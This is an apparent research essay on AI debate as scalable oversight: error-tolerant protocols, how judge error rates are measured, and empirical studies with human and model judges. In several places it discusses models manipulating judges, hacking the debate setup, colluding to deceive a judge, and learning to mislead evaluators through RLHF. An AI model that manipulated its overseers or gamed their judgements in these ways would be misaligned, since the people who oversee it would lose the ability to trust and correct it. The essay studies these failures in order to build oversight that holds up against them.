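Irving gives a more worrying case in a comment on another post. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the judges share this optimism, *M*(*H*) will approve schemes that don't work, and well-trained debaters will reproduce the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly warns that research outputs will contain undetected systematic errors.

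A procedure that would be safe if *H* made no errors might be unsafe with a real human. Irving proposes adding an assumption about *H* and then looking for a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption holds. His candidate assumption is that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions *H* gets wrong.

If we do know where people go wrong, other remedies may be enough. In 2018, Irving and colleagues discussed one such weakness, *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Bob may be unable to correct a falsehood that the judge already believes, because his reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Suggested remedies include majority votes, training, better instructions, and identifying questions that people can't judge confidently.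 Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

For errors in unknown places, Irving changes the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a classifier *R*, which marks certain questions, under two rules:

- **Rewrite:** if the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
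- **Infrequent:** *R* can mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.

This power can be useful even though nobody trusts the debater who holds it. Suppose that Alice's claim is false and that she would win only because of human errors. If the assumption about *H* is true, the human errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. The debate then runs as if the human never made mistakes, and Alice loses.

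But this change also lets Bob mark questions that the human gets right and supply wrong answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. The change protects soundness but weakens completeness, because Alice may lose even when her claim is true. A developer could run a second debate in which Alice defends the opposite claim, but for some claims she would lose both debates.

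To see how much Alice needs, suppose μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can mark a thousand of them.

- If Alice's argument is a chain of 10,000 steps that must all hold, Bob wins by rewriting one.
- If she has 10,000 separate pieces of evidence, 8,000 of them favour her and she needs 6,000, Bob can turn a thousand against her and she still wins.
- If she has only a thousand pieces of evidence, Bob can rewrite all of them.

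So redundancy isn't enough by itself. The questions in Alice's argument must also make up a share of μ well above ε.

The result also assumes that Bob knows every mistake the human would make. If both debaters have limited computing power, Bob can use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful would still hold, but he isn't confident. In practice, the classifier is also far too large for Bob to write out. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, which is another of the things an overseer can do to a model.

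### Which questions does ε count?

Irving calls his own protocol misleading as stated because it doesn't specify μ, the distribution of questions on which errors are measured. This could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the human.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions can be very different from its accuracy in debates. Suppose people are wrong about one in a thousand ordinary questions, and the debaters learn to ask only the questions people get wrong. The judge is then 99.9% accurate on ordinary questions and always wrong in debates, so the 99.9% figure is almost useless for predicting whether the debates are safe.

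A developer can avoid this mismatch by watching the trained debaters and measuring judge error on the questions they ask. But the assumption that people rarely err then has to hold for strange questions chosen by opponents, for which there may be little independent evidence. The mix of questions also changes as the debaters improve and depends on which answers Bob can overrule, so an error rate measured halfway through training may not hold at the end.

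Other ways of stating the assumption have similar problems. Chen and colleagues count wrong answers among the queries that a computation actually makes, so they don't need to choose μ, but they need a computation that tolerates that many errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes a limit on how often the human carries out a check wrongly in each round, but the number has to be supplied for each application. If an opponent chooses the checks, the limit has to hold for the worst check available, not just on average.

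In the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Wei Dai worried that debaters would push judges towards types of question they had never considered, where people give confused answers or need a long time to think. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that assume people are mostly right about ordinary questions, and that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. He also suggested using human judgement on familiar questions to check specifications, programs and proofs, which could then replace human judgement in later steps.

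Dai doubted this would work for philosophy, where formal theories have often looked good at first and then turned out flawed. Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai objected that we can't formally describe the range in which our philosophical theories are right. He also thought an AI that answered every physics question with Newtonian physics would do disastrously, especially if it had adversaries. Irving answered that we can know the limits within which people have tested a theory without knowing what replaces it. A debater could then argue that a question lies outside those limits.

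Irving's answer seems right for cases where the limits of a theory are easier to see than its replacement. The drawback, which he acknowledges, is that the AI may have useful information that the protocol won't let anyone rely on. If many of the important questions are far from ordinary ones and the protocol leaves them unanswered, people will use less careful methods instead.

### Can anyone measure ε?

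In the comments on Irving's 2025 post, Dai asked how one would choose ε. Many important questions have no independent source of correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving gives two suggestions. The first is to put more resources into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with the experts. This requires knowing μ, which he says is hard. The second, which he admits "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on the tasks we care about, then lower it a little.

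The first suggestion can reveal mistakes that more effort would correct, but not those that the experts also make, so it may underestimate ε. It also requires many expert answers. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, one would need to find no errors in about 3,000 randomly drawn questions, each checked against an expert answer. The second suggestion sets ε by how much protection the developer can provide, which gives no reason to think that people err that rarely.

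The safety case sketch suggests gathering similar evidence by running trial debates, comparing judges' decisions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and checking for known biases in other subjects. It notes that results from mathematics may not carry over, that judges may have unknown biases, and that it is unclear how low systematic error needs to be. If a model imitates the human judges to save their time, its imitation errors also have to be limited.

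Dai's other objection concerned the protocol itself. In his example, an oracle replaces the human and says whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. μ is uniform over programs, and the debate is about one program *T*. The oracle's answers that bear on *T* concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can change all of those answers. Alice then seems to have little chance unless she can settle the question about *T* without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob picks his classifier after he sees the question. Irving didn't address the example in his reply, but his more detailed version of the protocol does start with the question.

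The same problem affects human judges if μ covers enough questions. With a trillion equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1%, Bob can mark a billion. Any argument that depends on fewer than a billion questions is lost, however careful it is. Limiting Bob's computing power doesn't obviously help, because a list of the few questions that matter to this debate is easy to describe.

If Bob had to choose his classifier before seeing the question, he could no longer target a particular argument. But he would choose the classifier that wins him the most debates overall, which might miss the human errors that matter in a given debate, so the original guarantee would no longer hold. A better repair might be to measure errors over kinds of question, so that Bob has to reject a whole kind at once. That repair would need evidence that people's mistakes follow such kinds, and Irving's post doesn't provide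 a protocol for it.

### Manipulating the judge

In the cases so far, the debaters found mistakes that the judge would have made anyway. A debater might also cause mistakes by flattering the judge, frightening them, or slowly changing what they believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for exploiting people's beliefs and biases. The term can cover both problems, but they need different remedies. A judge with a mistaken belief about statistics may be reliable on everything else, and better instructions may correct the belief. A manipulated judge may become unreliable about everything that follows, including the other debater's warnings.

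The oracle model can include manipulation, like other context effects, if everything the judge has read counts as part of the question. But Alice writes some of that text. Twenty words chosen from a list of a thousand can form 10⁶⁰ possible statements. Suppose that only one in 10⁵⁰ of these would manipulate the judge. Testing random statements would never find one, but Alice would have ten billion to choose from.

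In theory, Irving's rewrite rule could deal with this, because ten billion statements out of 10⁶⁰ are well within the fraction that Bob can mark. But Bob would still have to recognise them, and changing the judge's answer afterwards doesn't undo anything else Alice has talked the judge into doing.

Irving and colleagues made a simpler argument in 2018. They accepted that a sufficiently strong AI might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, but thought it unlikely that one short sentence could do it. If the rules keep statements short, manipulation takes many of them, and Bob can win by pointing out what Alice is doing. Early successful manipulation might also be noticeable, for example if one debater suddenly starts winning whenever it moves first. They note that detection doesn't help if the first successful attempt is enough to free a misaligned model.

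There is some evidence that short statements help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's debates. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting the judge and made training more stable. But they also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors, so they restrict an honest debater too. The judge was a language model, and it is unclear how far the result applies to people.

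A limit on each statement also doesn't limit the whole debate. A hundred twenty-word statements come to 2,000 words, so Bob's replies in between matter a great deal. He has to notice the manipulation and explain it briefly, and the judge has to believe him. The last condition seems least likely to hold, because Alice has been manipulating the same judge Bob has to warn. She could begin by making the judge distrust Bob.

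Bob could also accuse an honest Alice of manipulation. If the judge always believes such accusations, Bob wins debates that he should lose, and if the judge never does, they no longer protect against real manipulation. The judge therefore also needs to be reliable at recognizing manipulation, and a debater can look for mistakes there too.

Bob also might not want to object. Irving and colleagues consider a model that hacks the debate software so that both debaters win forever. Bob could still win by exposing the hack, but they are uneasy about relying on him to do so. Debate is safer if the models stay honest throughout training, and if debate can also correct a sudden, large defection. If only the first is true, nothing corrects a model that does defect. A human manipulated into rewarding both sides would create the same problem.

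One commenter on the safety case sketch expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". The authors replied that they were unsure too, but thought recursive debate makes honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency or manipulative move and can't bury it among many other claims. This is an advantage over ordinary debates between people, but only if the judge recognises the bad move. The judge of the 10,000-step argument would wrongly reject about ten sound steps, so the same rule lets a dishonest Bob win by disputing any one of them.

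## What experiments with human and model judges have measured

Researchers have measured how often debate judges reach the right verdict, but usually in a simpler game than the one in the theorems. The judge in doubly-efficient debate rules on one disputed step, whereas in most experiments the judge reads an exchange of up to about a thousand words and picks one of two answers to the original question. A wrong verdict can therefore mean that the judge misunderstood the decisive point, or that the honest debater never raised it.

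### Judges who start out wrong

Unlike the verifier in a protocol, people often have an opinion about a claim before the debate begins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether debate can correct such opinions. Its five human experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific or technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

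Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A comparison group used *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one of the two statements, the false one half of the time, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group did not change detectably, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%, so it may be no better than chance. Final accuracy differed by nine points between debate and consultancy, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time between two groups of this size. The experiment is decent evidence that debate moves misinformed people in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that they end up reliable.

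*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%. The consultant's one-sided advice reduced accuracy most among people who held mainstream beliefs. When the consultant argued against their first answer, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

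Judges' more confident verdicts are somewhat more likely to be right. In a pooled sample from the 2026 experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer who kept only the confident verdicts would discard nearly three quarters of the total, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

The same experiments give evidence on whether several judges are better than one. Groups of people who voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for single judges. A majority vote of three such judges would be right about 67% of the time if they erred independently, but the sample is too small to distinguish 62.5% from 67%. In the panels of language models, the experimenters gave each judge a true or false background belief, with one belief held by one more judge than the other.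 Panels of seven did no better than panels of three, as one would expect if judges share their errors. Discussion made panels less accurate when all the judges were copies of one model and had to reach a consensus, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

### Judges who check and judges who take someone's word

A verifier tests a claim that somebody else has pointed out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judge is a language model that sees the whole problem and a proposed solution. A critic says whether the solution is right and why, the proposer defends it, and the judge decides. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check.

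Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models. In each, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The baseline used the same proposer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

Debate improved the score in three pairings, by 14.0 and 15.7 points on the puzzles and by 7.3 or 14.0 points on the programming tasks, depending on the judge's prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate had no detectable effect in the other two pairings.

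The successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection for itself. In transcripts of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that the judges in the successful pairings had done their own checking in at least 91% of full debates. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. When a critic was present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

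The theorems assume that the judge verifies the debaters' claims, but here the judge only reported what they said. The second debater seems to have caused this, though five pairings are too few to be sure. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking failed together, the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

The experiment also leaves out dishonest critics. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody instructed it to mislead. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so they seem to have adopted its errors along with its insights. That is fine when the critic is helpful, but a critic trying to get a correct solution rejected might do much more harm.

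Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the successful pairings, judges who saw a single critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. This is weak evidence against the theory, in which extra turns let debate settle harder problems, because one failing input is enough to refute the claim that a program works, which leaves little for a third or fourth turn to add. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found no benefit from more turns and suggest that their school-level mathematics problems were likewise too simple.

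Debate helped some model judges and hurt others. In the 2026 experiments on prior beliefs, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4's instructions gave it a false background belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates. This last result is hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to a belief from its instructions may just be following them. Still, a developer who replaces human judges with a model can't assume that debate helps the model just because it helps people.

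### Persuasion with nobody to object

Debate relies on an opponent to expose false claims. Measuring how people respond to an unopposed persuader shows how much influence an opponent would have to counter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again.

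The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did, so AI influenced what people did as well as what they said they believed.

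The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and persuaders who made more checkable factual claims were more persuasive. The accuracy of those claims hardly mattered, and the share that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies. Listeners had no correct verdict to reach, so a large shift in opinion isn't necessarily an error. But the finding about false claims matters for debate, because if listeners rarely notice falsehoods by themselves, the other debater has to provide nearly all of the protection against them.

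The results also give some evidence from humans about limiting the length of statements. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It was then exactly as persuasive as the elite debaters were after eight hours of additional coaching, so an AI under such limits can still have considerable influence. The experiment changed length and speed together, so a word limit alone might reduce persuasion less.

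*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined questions that have right answers. When people weren't confident in their first answer, language models were equally good at persuading them of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Only about 12% of first answers were both confident and correct, since 21% were given with at least 90% confidence and 45% of those were wrong.

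In the same study, arguing for the truth gave human persuaders a larger advantage than it gave models, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. If so, the advantage of truth in one-sided conversation may shrink further as models improve.

### Judges much weaker than the debaters

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that there is a threshold of judging ability, and looking for it requires varying the gap between judge and debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied this gap using language models in four games, including debate.

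They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an opponent's rating is *d* points higher than yours, your chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The aim was to find how a model's rating in each role changes with its general rating.

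In debate, models that were more capable overall were better judges, but debaters that were more capable overall were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. This suggests that a judge doesn't lose accuracy merely because the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for the next best game.

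Debate's apparent lead over the other three games comes mostly from its higher baseline, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for a 400-point gap also comes from fitted lines, because the general ratings of the tested models span only 274 points. Each set of debate questions had only 20 items. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, and note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

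### Hiding a text from the judge

Some experiments represent a gap in ability with chatbot ratings, but more of them let the debaters read something the judge can't.

Parrish and colleagues published the earliest experiments with human judges in 2022. In two studies, people with limited time answered hard reading-comprehension questions after seeing one or two rounds of opposing arguments. The arguments didn't make them more accurate.

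Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters, which the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations verified by the software, up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

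The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The mistakes judges made in debate also looked fixable. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in a third the judge had ended the debate too early. But in consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at withholding it. When GPT-4 was used as the debater and consultant, the two methods did not differ.

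Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with stronger models. To make a debater more persuasive, they generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

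They also found that as debaters became more persuasive, they improved more when defending the right answer than the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it shows how much judges' accuracy depends on someone being there to refute the lie.

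Hidden-text experiments are a good test of one assumption in the theorems. The judge in *Debate is efficient with your time* reads a few bits of a huge transcript and depends on a debater to point to the right ones. People in the experiments are in much the same position when they read a few certified sentences of a long story, and evidently they can often use such pointers well.

The debaters' extra information is a poor substitute for greater ability, however. A reader with access to the story and enough time nearly always gets these questions right, so the judge can understand whatever the debaters quote. As Michael and colleagues point out, a debate with no length limit could reveal the entire story and remove the gap. Quotation can't close a gap in ability. If a stronger model disputes whether a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is valid, the judge may have every line of it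 and still be unable to decide. The certified quotations also give the judge evidence that neither debater can fake, which many real disputes lack.

A judge who hasn't read the story will do better after hearing almost anything relevant about it, so hiding the text also makes any source of information look useful. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, and infer that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

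Later experiments have therefore tried other gaps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random, but on tasks without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. A calculator or a somewhat larger model is a modest advantage compared with the one scalable oversight is supposed to handle.

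### What debate is compared with

A claim that debate helps is always a claim about debate compared with something else, usually consultancy. The main figures from the human experiments, and from Khan and colleagues' model judges, look like this:

| Experiment | Judges | Before or without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
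| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF rewards whatever sounds true. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time, which also prevents a judge from doing well just by agreeing.

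This choice of baseline has a large effect on the apparent gain from debate. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half of the time, the judge's accuracy is ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%. If the consultant is right nine times out of ten, the same judge's accuracy is 76%. A debate that gets the judge to 70% is 10 points above the first baseline but 6 points below the second.

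Neither comparison is clearly the right one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that beating a consultant assigned an answer at random only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, but current models usually choose the correct one. In one check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on over 90% of school mathematics problems. A judge who believed everything it said would score better than most judges in the table while providing no oversight.

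Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the incentive directly. They compare the probability the judge gives to a model's answer when the model argues for the truth and when the same model argues for the falsehood. In the example above, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the difference of their logarithms is about 0.29. A larger difference means the model loses more by lying, regardless of what current models choose to do. This seems closer to what a developer needs to know, since oversight is supposed to work on models that would lie when they would gain from it. In a small trial with 100 questions and one judge model, debate scored highest on this measure. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone, possibly because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead.

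One-sided help isn't always harmful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone, though nobody had told the assistant to argue for wrong answers.

Training may produce the dishonest consultant without anyone asking for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two kinds of training on question answering and programming. Models trained with an imperfect reward standing in for human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. When models were rewarded only for correct answers, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or even fell, and many evaluators of the question-answering model chose "unsure" because its explanations weren't convincing.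 A rise in either approval or correctness therefore need not bring a similar rise in the other, and an accuracy measured before such training may not hold after it. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, which used capable models, listeners still mostly failed to notice false claims, which suggests that evaluators haven't become any safer since.

### From an average to a bound

Soundness has to hold for every question and every strategy the dishonest debater could use, but the experiments measure judges' average accuracy over a particular set of questions and debaters. High average accuracy therefore can't establish that the assumption about the judge holds, though low accuracy is evidence that it fails.

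Khan and colleagues measured 88% accuracy, and the remaining errors could be independent mistakes, which a majority vote would remove, or questions that all judges get wrong, which a debater could seek out. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to show the same debate to many people. The debate experiment with 92 judges gave each person a single debate on one of 100 possible subtopics, so on average there was less than one judge per subtopic.

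Khan and colleagues' choice of questions and judges also makes their results less informative about systematic errors, which matter most here. They used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and called it unambiguous. This made it possible to score the judges, but it removed any question that careful people tend to get wrong. They also selected their human judges partly for agreeing with one another. Both decisions are sensible for comparing debate with consultancy.

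Debaters that choose the best of 16 arguments search very little compared with what training can do, and the MNIST debates showed that a judge's remaining errors can bunch together once the debaters search harder. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy increased with the debaters' persuasiveness, so stronger debaters don't always make things worse. But that trend covers only debaters available in 2024, and a better debater might find weaknesses in the judge that those debaters missed.

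A theorem could take the error rate of a specific check as an input. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* needs two rates for each round: how often the check passes a false claim when people carry it out properly, and how often people carry it out wrongly. One could measure both for a narrow task, such as deciding whether a quoted sentence supports a stated conclusion. An opponent would first search for cases that people misjudge, and then many new judges would decide each case. The measured performance would be worse than the accuracies in the table, but far more relevant. It would hold only for opponents no better at searching than the one in the test, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement as models improve.

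## Questions whose answers are not simply true or false

An error rate makes sense only for questions that have a right answer, and the theorems assume that every question has one. In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is the set of inputs whose answer is "yes", and every other input has the answer "no". The set is fixed before the debate, and nothing the debaters argue can change it.

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a procedure *M* to define the set of questions whose correct answer is "yes". A question belongs to the set if *M* would output "yes" with people answering every query. If people's answers are random, *M* has to output "yes" with probability above 2/3 for questions in the set and below 1/3 for the rest. Suppose the question is whether a contract clause is fair, and *M* would output "yes" half the time. The theorem then doesn't apply and the debate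 has no correct outcome, even though "people are evenly divided" would be an informative answer.

### Truth as the result of a procedure

Under this definition, a clause is fair if people would call it fair at the end of the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this standard as "extremely extensive human reflection".

This is probably the best standard oversight can hope to meet. It is far more demanding than the usual training standard, a rater's opinion after a short look at an answer. It can also draw on evidence beyond opinion, because *M* can call for an experiment and the oracle can return the result. Someone who objects that *M* would get a question wrong presumably has a reason, and if people would accept that reason on reflection, the developer can add it to the procedure.

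But people may answer a question badly however long they think about it. European physicians defended bloodletting for centuries, and a debate with those physicians as judges would have trained models to recommend it. A procedure that included a controlled trial might have corrected them, because its result wouldn't have depended on what they believed. The objection is harder to answer when no measurement could help. The defence shows only that developers have no better standard, and the best available standard may still be poor.

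### Moral questions

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients, one aged 30 and one aged 60 who has waited longer. In one procedure, people consider the years of life gained and then the fairness of the queue, while in another they consider these in the opposite order. If the order affects their conclusions, the procedures give different verdicts, and debate can faithfully reproduce either. Choosing between the procedures is then a moral decision, which the developer makes before the debate starts. Using a second debate to make that choice would require a procedure for that debate too.

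Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that someone can believe debate works for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that are initially wrong. They suggested picking a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and seeing how the bias changes as debates lengthen from one step to two or three.

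Such a test doesn't always need an answer key. For example, people tend to prefer a policy that "saves 200 of 600 people" to one under which "400 of 600 people die", although the outcomes are the same. If debate makes this preference disappear, it has removed an inconsistency. But people can be consistent and wrong, so the test can reveal that a judge is bad but can't confirm that a judge is good.

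### Words whose meaning can shift

A question can have a right answer and still be hard to debate because its words are vague. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one, before judges who weren't experts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

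In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points. The researchers therefore made the debates recursive, so that each round was about a single claim from the round before. This made ambiguity the main problem, because debaters couldn't define every term within the 250 characters allowed for an argument.

One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The argument works only if "the iceberg" changes its meaning halfway through:

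| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater can change what it claims to have meant depending on which step the honest debater disputes. It can say it meant the ice alone if the dispute is over whether displacement increases, and the ice and the air if the dispute is over whether the water spills over. Each defence is sound by itself, and the judge may never see both.

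Penalizing ambiguity wouldn't help, since honest debaters limited to 250 characters are ambiguous too. Asking the opponent which meaning they intend works when a single word has two meanings, but fails when there are more terms to clarify than the judge has time to read about. Barnes and colleagues' main remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later rounds.

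### From "true" to "better"

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report a more basic rule change. They stopped asking judges whether a claim is true, because some claims, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, are not clearly true or false. They instead asked judges which of two answers to a question is better. "France has no king" is a better answer to "Is the King of France bald?" than "yes" or "no".

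Barnes and Christiano also dealt with arguments in which every claim is true but the whole is misleading. For instance, a debater might argue that a cold remedy works because everyone who took it recovered within two weeks. The claim about recovery is true, but people recover from colds in two weeks anyway. An honest debater who can only dispute individual claims has no way to object. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything put forward in that round. The honest debater can choose this question and explain why the argument misleads.

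A third change let debaters ask a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer, about the wording of the original puzzle. This keeps the debaters from choosing the interpretation, but the question-definer still has to choose one.

Comparing answers still fits the formalism, because "is *A* better than *B*?" is a yes-or-no question. But the best answer wins only if the comparisons form a ranking, and they may not. Suppose three raters compare Alaska, Bali and Crete as vacation spots. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers Bali, then Crete, then Alaska, and the third prefers Crete, then Alaska, then Bali. Two of the three prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Crete, and two prefer Crete to Alaska. Whichever place Alice proposes, Bob can propose another that the majority prefers. Each rater is consistent, so the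 cycle comes from the majority vote, the same step that removes random errors.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

Debates can be short because a debater who loses one point loses the debate. This rule is right for a proof, but not for a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence.

Suppose the question is whether a painting is genuine, and Alice has ten independent clues, each twice as likely to turn up if the painting is genuine as if it is not. If the odds start even, the clues raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. If Bob then shows that one clue is worthless, the odds are still 512 to 1, but under the usual rule Alice loses because one of her claims failed.

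Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. Alice can then also give a total for all ten clues, and Bob can dispute the total by choosing a part of it to challenge, as in the prime-counting debate. Irving and colleagues note that this works perfectly if the pieces combine through something like addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

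Checking clues one by one works when they are independent, because the logarithms of their odds add up. But suppose all ten clues come from one letter, which is either reliable or forged. Each clue alone favours the painting by 2 to 1, and so do all ten together. If Alice combines them as though they were independent, Bob won't find her error by examining each clue separately. The judge also has to understand probability well enough to follow Bob's objection.

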